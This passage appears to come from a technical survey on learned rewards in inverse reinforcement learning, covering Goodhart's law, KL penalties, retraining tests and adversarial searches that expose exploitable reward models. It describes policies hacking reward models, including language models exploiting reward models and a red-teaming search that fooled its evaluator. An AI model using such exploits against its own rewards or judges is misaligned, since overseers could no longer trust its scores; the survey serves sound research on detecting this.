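In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one, so a weak optimiser can't explain the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the behaviour in the data approached the mouth from the front, so a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth went with better feeding. The learned reward used this signed distance instead of its absolute value, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head scored highest. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun, and removing irrelevant features,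 such as joint angles and velocities, greatly improved the result.

IRL has a further problem that learning from comparisons doesn't. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) point out that early in training a discriminator can use either relevant or irrelevant features to tell the learner from the expert. As the learner improves, the relevant features stop distinguishing the two, and the discriminator has to rely on irrelevant ones, such as the lighting or the position of objects that don't matter. In their simulated robot tasks, a GAIL agent that learned from camera images could lift a block but failed when two extra blocks lay on the table. A version of GAIL also did worse when the gripper's colour changed between the demonstrations and training. The end of a successful imitation run may therefore be the worst time to freeze a discriminator and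 reuse it.

Żołna and colleagues' remedy uses the opening frames of each episode, which come before anything relevant to the task has happened. If the discriminator can tell the expert's opening frames from the learner's, it must be using something irrelevant, so training penalises it for doing so. The resulting agents reached expert level on four manipulation tasks. The method works only for irrelevant features that appear in the chosen frames, so it wouldn't have caught the spoon.

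Combining demonstrations from several people can add spurious features, since each person has their own habits. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) notes that researchers usually pool the data, which hides where each habit came from. Keeping each person's data separate lets an algorithm favour features that indicate expert behaviour in all of the datasets.

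Some failures of this kind have causes other than the reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Agents were rewarded for collecting the coin but learned to run right instead. A policy trained on a recovered reward may do badly for the same reason.

### Why low training error does not limit regret

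The reward's 97.6 percent accuracy in the feeding task was measured on behaviour like the training data, but regret depends on its accuracy on the behaviour the optimised policy chooses, which may be very different.

In the earlier choice between quick delivery, slow delivery and rugs, the true returns are 10, 6 and 0. Suppose these options make up 90, 9.8 and 0.2 percent of the data, and the recovered reward is exactly right about both kinds of delivery but gives rugs 12. Its mean squared error on the data is 0.002 × 12² = 0.29. The optimised policy always chooses rugs, so its regret is 10, the largest possible. If rugs made up only 0.001 percent of the data, the error would fall to 0.0014 but the regret would still be 10. A training error above zero, however small, therefore can't rule out this outcome unless something also limits how rare the chosen behaviour can be in the data.

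The missing quantity is coverage. Write D(a) for the share of the data that contains option a and π(a) for the probability that the policy chooses it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\hat R - R|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{D(a)}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\hat R - R)^2\big]}$$

For a policy that always uses rugs, the sum is 1/0.002 = 500, so the limit is √500 × √0.288 = 12, which equals the error. For a policy that always delivers quickly, the sum is 1.1 and the limit is about 0.6.

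*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives similar limits on regret. If a policy picks whatever the learned reward scores highest, its regret is at most the estimation error multiplied by a factor that depends on the worst-covered policy. If it first subtracts a penalty for poor coverage from each score, the factor depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. In the example, with a coverage coefficient of one divided by each option's share of the data, such a penalty changes the scores from 10, 6 and 12 to about 9.8, 4.4 and 0.0, so the robot delivers quickly. However, the method requires knowing the size of the estimation error and the coverage of every policy, which *Pointwise or Pairwise* acknowledges is difficult in practice.

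A very small training error can be reassuring if the data cover everything the new policy could do, but a competent expert's demonstrations rarely cover that much.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, it implies that the true return will first rise and later fall as a policy optimises a proxy. Karwowski and colleagues explain this by representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts for each state and action. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, whose corners are policies that always take the same action in each state. A reward function gives the direction in this space along which return rises fastest.

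If the angle between the true and recovered rewards is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the shape and moves in the direction of the recovered reward also gains true return. Eventually it reaches a face, and it can then raise the recovered return further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true return.

For example, a cleaning robot can do nothing, deliver all the dirt, or deliver half and cover the rest. The true returns for these options are 0, 10 and 6, and the recovered reward gives 0, 8 and 9. The angle between the two rewards is about 29 degrees. A robot that starts by choosing each option a third of the time has a true return of 5.3. Moving in the direction of the recovered reward reduces the probability of doing nothing until it reaches zero, and by then the true return is 7.9. After that, the robot can only shift probability between the other two options.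 The recovered reward favours covering half the dirt, so the robot ends up always doing that, and the true return falls to 6.

Optimising the recovered reward may never start to lower the true reward, especially if the angle between the two rewards is small. This explains why a rise and then a fall in true reward was common but far from universal in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments.

It also suggests when to stop. If the engineer knows that the angle is at most θ, the rule is to stop as soon as the next step would gain less recovered return, per unit of distance in visit-count space, than sin θ times the steepest possible rate. In the example, the rate is 6.98 until the robot hits the face and 0.71 afterwards. With θ = 29 degrees, the threshold is about 3.4, so the robot stops at the face and keeps its true return of 7.9.

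Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents the fall, and it did so in all their experiments. But it stops optimisation as soon as any reward within the angle θ might start to fall, even if the true reward would keep rising. Stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Finding θ is the larger difficulty for IRL. An engineer who believed the angle was at most 5 degrees would set the threshold at 0.61 and continue all the way to 6. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from a costly but trustworthy evaluation such as expert judgement. The first estimate is hard to rely on for a recovered reward, given the earlier results on wrong behavioural models and changed environments.

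### Staying close to the demonstrator

The most common reply to all this is to optimise less freely, as developers of language models do with the penalty mentioned earlier. It is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

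where π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In IRL, a cloned copy of the expert could play the same part.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/τ) and rescales. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as an exponential tilting of the reference policy, which moves the policy from the data that trained the reward towards the regions where the reward is highest. In the delivery example, with the recovered reward of 10, 6 and 12 and the data as the reference, the results are:

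| Penalty strength τ | Share of rugs | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.2% | 9.59 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 9.81 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 9.88 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 9.83 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 8.92 |
| 0.25 | 87% | 1.31 |

This is the strongest case for the penalty. The recovered reward is badly wrong about rugs, but moderate optimisation still beats the demonstrator because the reward correctly favours quick delivery over slow.

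Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this protection holds. They treat the recovered reward as the true value plus an error. If the two are independent and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, then weakening the penalty lets the true value grow without limit. But if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than that, some policies get an enormous recovered reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy and achieving no more true value.

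To see why, suppose a policy raises its average score by 10 by occasionally producing behaviour with a huge score t. It needs to do this only 10/t of the time. The KL cost depends on how rare such behaviour is under the reference policy:

| Score t of the exploit | How often the policy uses it | KL cost if its reference probability is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL cost if it is e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
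| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, larger exploits are cheaper, and the penalty does almost nothing to discourage them.

Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores that two open language reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. Using the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the exploits described in the theory, which gain a lot of reward with little KL divergence, but the results cover only two models, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed. A discriminator's reward has no upper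 limit as D approaches 1, so anyone who reuses it has a reason to cap it, since a bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed problem.

Independence is the less plausible assumption, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. It fails in the rug example, where the error is large when the true value is low, because a robot that covers dirt isn't delivering it. The table for τ has only three options, so the tails are as light as they could be, yet a weak penalty still ends in disaster.

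A KL penalty on actions has another weakness in tasks with many steps. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, staying close to the base policy in every single decision, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper proposes a penalty on the difference in visit counts instead. It shows that

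$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

R is the true reward, R̃ the proxy and π_b the base policy. The two σ's are the standard deviations of R and R̃ under π_b, r is the correlation between R and R̃ under π_b, and χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from the base policy's. In the delivery example, r is 0.91. For always delivering quickly, the proxy gain is 0.33 standard deviations and the penalty term is 0.14, so the formula guarantees an improvement in R. For always using rugs, the gain is 2.0 and the penalty is 9.4, so the formula does not guarantee an improvement.

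In experiments with an insulin controller, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599. At their best strengths, the KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy, while the χ² penalty on visit counts of states and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. The researchers could identify those strengths only because they knew the true reward. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, it makes no difference whether the penalty is on actions or visit counts, which may be why the simpler penalty on actions has worked well enough there.

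All these penalties can give less protection the further the policy must move from the demonstrator's behaviour. This limits their use for anyone who froze a recovered reward to do much better than the demonstrator or to act in a changed environment, because both goals require the policy to move away from that behaviour.

### Will better reward models solve the problem?

Another reply is that these failures come from reward models that don't understand the task. A model that understood the purpose of cleaning would give a low score to covering dirt with a rug, even if its training data contained no such example. On this view, reward values outside the training data are weakly constrained only for a small network trained from scratch. A model that has learned a great deal about the world has further constraints from that knowledge, and these should get better as models improve.

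Karwowski and colleagues cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on language models, in which over-optimisation did less harm with larger reward models and more training data. Pre-training also makes image classifiers harder to fool.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the nonprofit FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward, such as IRL or the methods that train language models on human feedback. It rates the risk as low to medium for direct imitation. A policy that trains on a learned reward gains directly from any mistake in that reward, whereas a policy that copies demonstrations can at worst overfit to them. FAR.AI concedes that imitation is limited to around human performance.

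FAR.AI's main evidence that AI systems are not robust by default comes from KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14 percent of KataGo's training compute, and it beat a superhuman version 97 percent of the time. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because the whole aim of training is to resist an opponent. FAR.AI put the chance of solving the robustness problem before transformative AI arrives at 20 percent, and the chance that it will never be solved at 35 percent. These estimates and the risk rating are subjective and date from 2023.

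This is also a single rating for both uses of IRL, and it suits a frozen reward much better than adversarial imitation. FAR.AI itself says that human corrections to the reward during training reduce the risk, but warns that a policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them.

Reward models also have to become more robust as optimisation gets stronger. *Correlated Proxies* gives a small example in its language-model experiment, which used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward. The researchers wanted to train a policy directly on the larger model as a reference point, but left this out because, with enough optimisation, the policy hacked that model too.

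## Training a new policy on the frozen reward

The most direct way to find out whether a recovered reward is safe to optimise is a **retraining test**, in which a researcher freezes the reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and scores that policy by the true reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that earlier work usually reported only the performance of the co-trained policy, which was trained alongside the reward. Few researchers had tried retraining, and most described it only briefly. One such test, on Atari video games, took up half a page.

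### Why the co-trained policy's success is not enough

The co-trained policy learns from a long series of rewards, each slightly different from the last, and never has to learn from the final reward alone. Suppose that early in training a cleaning robot keeps driving into walls, so the discriminator penalises collisions and the robot stops. Later data contain no collisions, and after many more updates the discriminator may no longer penalise them. The original robot still avoids walls because it learned to while the penalty existed, but a new robot trained on the final reward would not be penalised for hitting them.

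McKinney and colleagues accept that this doesn't matter to someone who only wants a policy for the training environment. But they argue that a method used this way learns a policy with some help from a reward, and can't accurately be described as learning a reward.

### Running the test

A careful version of the test has five steps:

1. Freeze the recovered reward, so that nothing the new policy does can change it.
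2. Start a new policy from random weights, along with any value estimates it uses, so that it inherits nothing from the co-trained policy.
3. Train it with several random seeds and several training budgets.
4. Score it by the true reward, and also record its return under the recovered reward.
5. Compare it with the expert, the co-trained policy, and a policy that the same algorithm trained on the true reward with the same budget.

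The random seeds have to vary for both learning the reward and training the new policy. Training fifty new policies on a single recovered reward tests that reward thoroughly but provides very little evidence about the method that produced it. If a method produces a bad reward three times in ten, a researcher who learns three rewards has about a 34 percent chance of getting only good ones and missing the problem. With ten rewards, that chance falls to about 3 percent.

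Training on the true reward shows how much the algorithm could have achieved. If it fails there too, the researcher can't judge the recovered reward by the algorithm's failure on it. Outside simulation, the researcher has to score the policy by a substitute for the true reward, such as the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its destination.

### Early evidence that retraining fails

McKinney and colleagues devoted a paper to this test. They learned rewards from synthetic comparisons between short clips of behaviour, with errors at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so their results bear on IRL only indirectly. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the policy trained alongside the reward, up to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each,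 for 50 retraining runs per setting.

More practice produced better co-trained policies but worse retrained ones, so choosing the setting by the co-trained policy alone would have meant choosing the one with the worst rewards. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the training data explain this. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips came from a policy that already ran well, so the reward model was trained on little of the range from bad to good behaviour that a new policy goes through as it learns. With 1 million steps, the clips covered that range much better. The effect didn't show up clearly in their small grid environments.

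In one of those grids, called "stay inside", two rooms are joined by a doorway and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The co-trained policies rarely went outside, so the comparisons left the reward for being outside almost unconstrained. When a single neural network represented the reward, some new policies did much better than their co-trained counterparts, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, each fitted to a different resampling of the data, every new policy did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart. The co-trained policies performed about the same with either kind of reward.

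Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. Suppose one network's errors on 100 unvisited cells are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error is typically about 2.5. If the errors are also independent across the five networks, averaging cuts the standard deviation to 0.45 and the largest error to about 1.1. If the true reward is 2 inside the room and 0 outside, an optimiser will usually leave the room when trained on a single network's reward, but usually won't when trained on the average. The benefit is smaller in practice because real networks fitted to overlapping data share some of their errors, and averaging doesn't remove an error that all five make.

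In their 2024 work on EvIL, Sapora and colleagues found the failures mentioned earlier by running retraining tests on IRL proper. They gave a GAIL-style algorithm 100 expert demonstrations of simulated robot movement, then trained new policies on the final reward in the same environment. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the new policy ended with a negative return. For Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the new policies stopped improving well short of good performance.

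They then changed how the algorithm learned the reward, in three main ways:

- The discriminator trained on the behaviour of every past version of the learner, which keeps early mistakes such as the wall collisions in its data.
- Five discriminators trained alongside five separate policies, and the reward was their average.
- The algorithm occasionally reset the learner to random weights, less and less often as training went on, so that the discriminator kept seeing how a beginner behaves.

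With these changes and some smaller adjustments, new policies trained on the learned rewards did much better, given enough training time. Walker and Ant still needed a lot of training, so Sapora and colleagues added potential shaping, which can make the best policy easier to find. They searched for a shaping term by trial and error, keeping those under which a new policy's return rose fastest. With shaping, new policies matched or exceeded the expert for Hopper and Humanoid, and for Ant they scored thousands of points higher than policies trained on the unmodified method's reward. Shaping also helped when 5 percent of actions were random, and when the robots' limbs had different lengths from those in the demonstrations.

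The search used 300 rounds of 64 candidates, or 19,200 partial training runs per task, which is sensible only if the simulator needs little compute. It favoured candidates that made the recovered reward faster to optimise and did not use the true reward. If the recovered reward was exploitable, the search could therefore have led the policy to the exploit sooner.

### Exploitation or slow learning?

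A retrained policy can fail because the reward is wrong or because the algorithm couldn't optimise it. The true return is low in both cases, but the return under the recovered reward usually distinguishes them. In the cleaning robot example, the recovered reward gives 8 to quick delivery and 12 to covering the dirt with rugs, while the true returns are 10 and 0. The third and fourth rows below are invented.

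| Policy | Return under the recovered reward | True return | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, delivering quickly | 8 | 10 | The reference |
| New robot that covers the dirt | 12 | 0 | Exploitation |
| New robot that mostly wanders | 1 | 1 | The search failed |
| New robot that delivers nearly as quickly | 7.9 | 9.7 | Passed |

If the new policy beats the expert under the recovered reward but does much worse under the true one, the problem is the reward, and more training would only make the result worse. If the new policy scores below the expert under both rewards, the training algorithm has failed to find a policy that scores higher under the recovered reward, because the expert's behaviour shows that a higher score was possible.

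A failed search leaves the reward untested. The researcher can then train for longer, use another algorithm, add shaping, or start the new policy as a copy of the expert. If the copy's true return stays high as it trains, the reward at least supports good behaviour once a policy has found it. If its recovered return rises while its true return falls, the policy is exploiting the reward in a way that the slow start had hidden. If the policy stays close to the expert, that is weaker evidence about whether the reward can be exploited, because an exploit may lie too far from the expert's behaviour for gradual changes to reach.

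In the "stay inside" grid, the near-zero returns came from the rewards, not from slow learning, because the environment was small enough for McKinney and colleagues to compute the best policy under each reward directly (with a small bonus for varied actions). The EvIL results are harder to interpret. Shaping can't change which policy is best, so its gains must have come from faster learning. The earlier changes altered the reward itself and may have corrected errors, made the reward easier to learn from, or both. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the policies that stopped improving may have been stuck in a local optimum, which would be a failure of the policy search.

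### Removing the expert's habits from the reward

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method with which Fu and colleagues had retrained policies in changed environments in 2017, gives the discriminator a special form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here π is the policy trained alongside the reward, g is the reward to keep, and h is a shaping term to discard. D already includes the learner's action probabilities, so f, unlike GAIL's reward, doesn't have to encode the difference between expert and learner.

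When the learner matches the expert, D equals one half everywhere, so e^f equals the expert's probability of each action. As a reward, f would favor whatever the expert did, much like the reward for pressing "right" in the corridor example. Splitting f into g and h deals with this because g depends only on the state, so it can reward being at the goal but not pressing a button. Any preference among actions has to come from h, through the states they lead to. Fu and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are suitably connected, then g equals the true reward plus a constant.

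They tested this in three changed environments. In random problems with 16 states and new transition probabilities, the best policy under the state-only reward was also the best under the true reward, while a version whose reward could depend on actions barely beat random behaviour. In a maze where the opening moved from one side to the other, only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The hardest test was a four-legged robot with two legs disabled and shrunk, which had to find a new way of moving:

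| Training for the disabled robot | Average score over 5 runs |
|---|---|
| On the true reward | 315.5 |
| On the frozen state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| None (GAIL policy from the intact robot) | −58.8 |

The robot turned to face the right way and crawled on its hind legs, so the reward captured something about moving forward. But it scored only 41 percent of what the same algorithm achieved with the true reward, and we can't tell from the published scores whether the reward or the policy search caused the shortfall.

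Restricting the reward to states also hurts performance when the true reward depends on actions. In HalfCheetah, with the environment unchanged, the state-only version scored 892 as an imitation method, while the unrestricted version scored 1,839. McKinney and colleagues note that HalfCheetah's true reward depends on the action and the next observation, which probably explains the lower score.

### Real ships, and a reward that paid for loitering

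Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (*Does Latent Context Help?*, 2026) ran the retraining test on rewards learned from 3,186 recorded voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 cells, each about 7 kilometres wide, and the agent chose which neighbouring cell to enter next. They trained the new policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using three seeds per method. Nobody knows the captains' true reward, so they scored each new policy by how often it reached destinations from held-out voyages.

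| Frozen reward | Episodes in which the new policy reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 8.9% |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL, a weighted sum of features | 38.5% at its peak, then 17.5% |
| Neural network discriminator, log D − log(1 − D) | 59.1% |
| The same, adjusted to each ship | 59.2% |
| GAIL's discriminator, −log(1 − D) | 61.7% |
| AIRL with a state-only reward | 80.9% |

The second row is a case of exploitation. As training continued, the agents learned to loiter in high-reward areas instead of going to the goal. The rate rose and then fell by more than half, whereas slow learning would have made it rise too little. The maximum causal entropy method's own planner also produced routes that followed the right corridor but never ended at the goal, which suggests that the problem is the reward, not PPO. This is a little surprising given the earlier argument for methods that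 solve for the best policy at every step, but that argument covers only the features on the list, and a weighted sum of 20 features may not have been able to represent how much reaching the goal matters. If the test had stopped at the peak, it would have shown a mediocre reward and missed the loitering.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also found that new policies trained on the frozen ship-specific reward reached the goal in 59.2 percent of episodes, while the policy trained alongside that reward reached it in only 4.2 percent. This is the reverse of the usual failure, and judging the reward by its co-trained policy would have meant rejecting a usable reward.

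Accuracy in predicting captains' next moves also could not replace the test of training a new policy on the reward. The learned reward with the best predictions came from an earlier implementation of the ship-specific method, and new policies trained on it had a success rate of 35 percent, give or take 24 points between seeds. Success rate is itself a limited score because it ignores route length. New policies trained on the neural rewards took less direct routes than real ships, and a planner that used these rewards produced routes 12 to 14 times too long, which would not be acceptable to a shipping company even if the ship arrived.

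### Rewards written as code

Another approach is to restrict the reward to a short program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a set of candidate reward functions in Python from examples of expert and random behaviour. A program scores well if it gives high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. The language model then revises the better programs using the states they got wrong, and the best versions go on to the next round. If needed, *GRACE* trains a policy on the best program so far and adds the policy's behaviour to the non-expert examples.

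The main test was BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "open the red door". Here the reward program was normally finished before any policy trained on it. GRACE used 8 expert demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. The comparison policy trained on the true reward, which is given only for success.

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
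| Open a door at a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors in order | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Policies trained on GRACE's rewards matched or beat those trained on the true reward in 16 of the 20 individual tasks, and came within 0.08 in three others. They sometimes did better because a program can reward progress toward the target, while the true reward gives nothing until the end. This is the best evidence so far that a recovered reward can still work when a new policy is trained on it, though these environments are small and a program can read every object's position directly. GRACE did less well on a simulated Humanoid, where its policy earned about 90 percent of the true-reward score and GAIL, with 200 demonstrations,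 scored slightly higher. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble with the long lists of numbers describing the robot's state.

The exception is the task with the matching door, where the agent has to find a key, note its colour and open the door of the same colour. Success fell from 0.79 with the true reward to 0.35 with the learned one. Yet GRACE's rewards reportedly reached perfect accuracy on all the BabyAI tasks, giving every expert state a higher value than every bad one. The bad states came from an untrained agent moving more or less at random, which would rarely open any door, so perfect accuracy on them doesn't show that a reward program distinguishes the right door from the wrong one. It is unclear whether the policy exploited the reward or failed to learn from it. Comparing the policy's return under the program with the expert's would settle this.

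On the task with two doors, the first program fitted the data and was correct, but the agent got stuck because the program gave it no guidance along the way. The agent learned the task quickly once the language model had added shaping terms, using complete expert episodes as a guide. On the same task, the method also often proposed incorrect programs that ignored the order of the doors. Shaping would not have fixed those programs, but a single example of the doors opened in the wrong order would have exposed the error. Someone has to notice that a policy has failed before choosing either remedy, and that requires a measure of success other than the program itself.

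In the ball-sorting task, GRACE sometimes wrote a program that rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. This reward is plainly exploitable, but the success rates in this test can't reveal the flaw because training on the true reward also scored zero.

Some recent methods finish the reward before training any policy. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write candidate rewards as code, and chooses among them by checking how often an expert episode outscores recorded episodes and noisy copies of itself. It then labels a fixed dataset with the chosen reward and trains a policy on that data offline. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) likewise trains the reward once and the policy once. These methods have no co-trained policy to report, so their ordinary results already serve as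 a retraining test. In some cases, PROF's policies matched or beat those trained on the true reward. But offline algorithms usually keep a policy close to the recorded data, which gives it less chance to find an exploit.

### Language models trained on rewards from demonstrations

Most of the recent work that learns a language model's reward from expert answers keeps updating the reward. For example, *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a reasoning model together with a critic that learns to distinguish the model's answers from an expert's. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) alternates between training a critic to score the steps of an argument and training a model on those scores. This method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best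 of three versions of the reward each time. One model solved 85.8 percent of grade-school maths problems with the best version and 38.4 percent with the version that scored every token, compared with 70.1 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy on new questions did not, which Fanconi and colleagues call reward–task decoupling. Updating the critic throughout training did not prevent it.

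In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) restrict the reward to eight properties of an answer, including its length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They refit the discriminator as the policy changes, because one fitted only to the initial policy can reward cues that no longer separate its answers from the expert's. Starting from a fine-tuned model, their method won 85.8 percent of decided comparisons against the original model, while fine-tuning alone won 79.0 percent. Training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without learning from the demonstrations, lowered the figure to 73.8 percent, so the demonstrations added something that the scores lacked. Wiliński and colleagues also identified a shortcut through answer length, and they warn that even a small, readable reward can be over-optimised.

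*IR³* (2026) gives the clearest figures for a reward that was recovered first and optimised afterwards. It recovers a reward from the outputs of an expert language model, then trains another model on that reward. The trained model scored 4.41 on the true reward, compared with 4.55 for the expert and 2.15 for the starting model, so it closed about 94 percent of the gap. Training directly on the expert's outputs as preferred answers, without a recovered reward, reached 4.52.

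That is a good result, but the test was mild because the starting model's outputs were already close to the expert's, with a KL divergence of only 0.046, so the new model didn't have to change much. A language model also starts from pretrained weights, whereas the robots above started from random weights and went through many kinds of strange behaviour during training.

Frozen rewards also seem to work for choosing among answers. Fanconi and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest learned reward. This beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings, and rewards learned on one dataset or with one model helped on other datasets and models. But this method can only select answers the model was already fairly likely to write. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the model's usual answers, and deliberately searching for high-scoring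 failures can go further still.

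## Searching for policies that exploit the reward

A retraining test finds an exploit only if ordinary training happens to reach one. Training optimizes only the recovered return, so it does not favor high-scoring policies that fail the task over those that do it. An **adversarial policy search** looks specifically for policies on which the recovered reward disagrees with a judge, a second measure of performance that played no part in learning the reward.

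In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared over-training a policy with searching for disagreement as ways to exploit reward models for language models. In one experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward and labelled the data for a smaller one, the proxy. An attack succeeded if it produced an answer that the proxy scored higher than an ordinary answer and the true reward scored lower. Training a policy on the proxy for three times the best-performing number of steps produced a successful attack on about 8 percent of 128 prompts, while a search aimed at disagreement succeeded on 99 percent or more. The over-trained policy's answers were often still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting, so anyone who tested the proxy only by training a policy on it would have thought it much safer than it was.

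### What the search maximises

The objective combines a high recovered return, a low score from the judge and a limit on strange behaviour:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi,\hat R) - \lambda\, J(\pi,V) - \beta\, D(\pi,\pi_{ref}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi,\hat R) \ge T$$

R̂ is the recovered reward, V is the judge, and D measures how far the policy is from a reference policy, such as a copy of the expert. T is a minimum recovered return, and λ and β weight the other two terms.

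Without the threshold T, the search can go badly wrong, even though the objective already rewards a high recovered return. Suppose again that the recovered reward gives 10 to quick delivery and 12 to covering the dirt. The other two rows of the table are invented, and the table leaves out the distance term.

| Policy | Recovered return | Judge's score | Objective with λ = 1 | Objective with λ = 10 |
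|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers quickly | 10 | 10 | 0 | −90 |
| Delivers quickly, then circles the bin | 23 | 10 | 13 | −77 |
| Covers the dirt | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Tips the bin out on the floor | −10 | −10 | 0 | 90 |

With λ = 1, the search picks the robot that circles the bin. The learned reward overrates this robot, but the robot does the task. A larger λ penalises good behaviour more, but the search then picks the robot that empties the bin on the floor, which already has a very low learned reward. Requiring a learned return of at least 10, which is the expert's return, rules out that robot and leaves the one that covers the dirt.

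Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12 and used the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt as the threshold. They also measured success by a stricter rule, which required the answer's true reward to be in roughly the bottom 5 percent. By that rule, the full method succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when the two reward models had equal weights and 0 percent without the threshold.

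The distance term limits the search to behaviour that could occur and that someone could judge. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) learned a reward by asking a simulated user to label imagined behaviour, some of which the algorithm had generated to score as highly as possible under the current reward. The algorithm penalised trajectories more heavily the less likely they were under a learned model of the environment. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when every imagined trajectory followed that model exactly. In a navigation task where the agent would later start from a part of the map it had never seen, the method learned the task only without the penalty.

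If the policy acts in the real environment or an accurate simulator, everything it does is possible, and the limit can be looser. The search is most informative under the limit that the eventual user will apply. A developer should therefore search with the same KL penalty they plan to use when optimising the frozen reward, or with no penalty if they plan to use none.

### Choosing the judge

In simulation, the true reward can be used to judge whether a policy exploits the learned reward. Elsewhere, the test needs another measure, such as the share of voyages that arrive, and the search may find policies that exploit flaws in that measure too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) records an example from Mikayel Samvelyan, whose team built Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The search maximised an evaluator model's score and found prompts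 that fooled the evaluator as well as the target.

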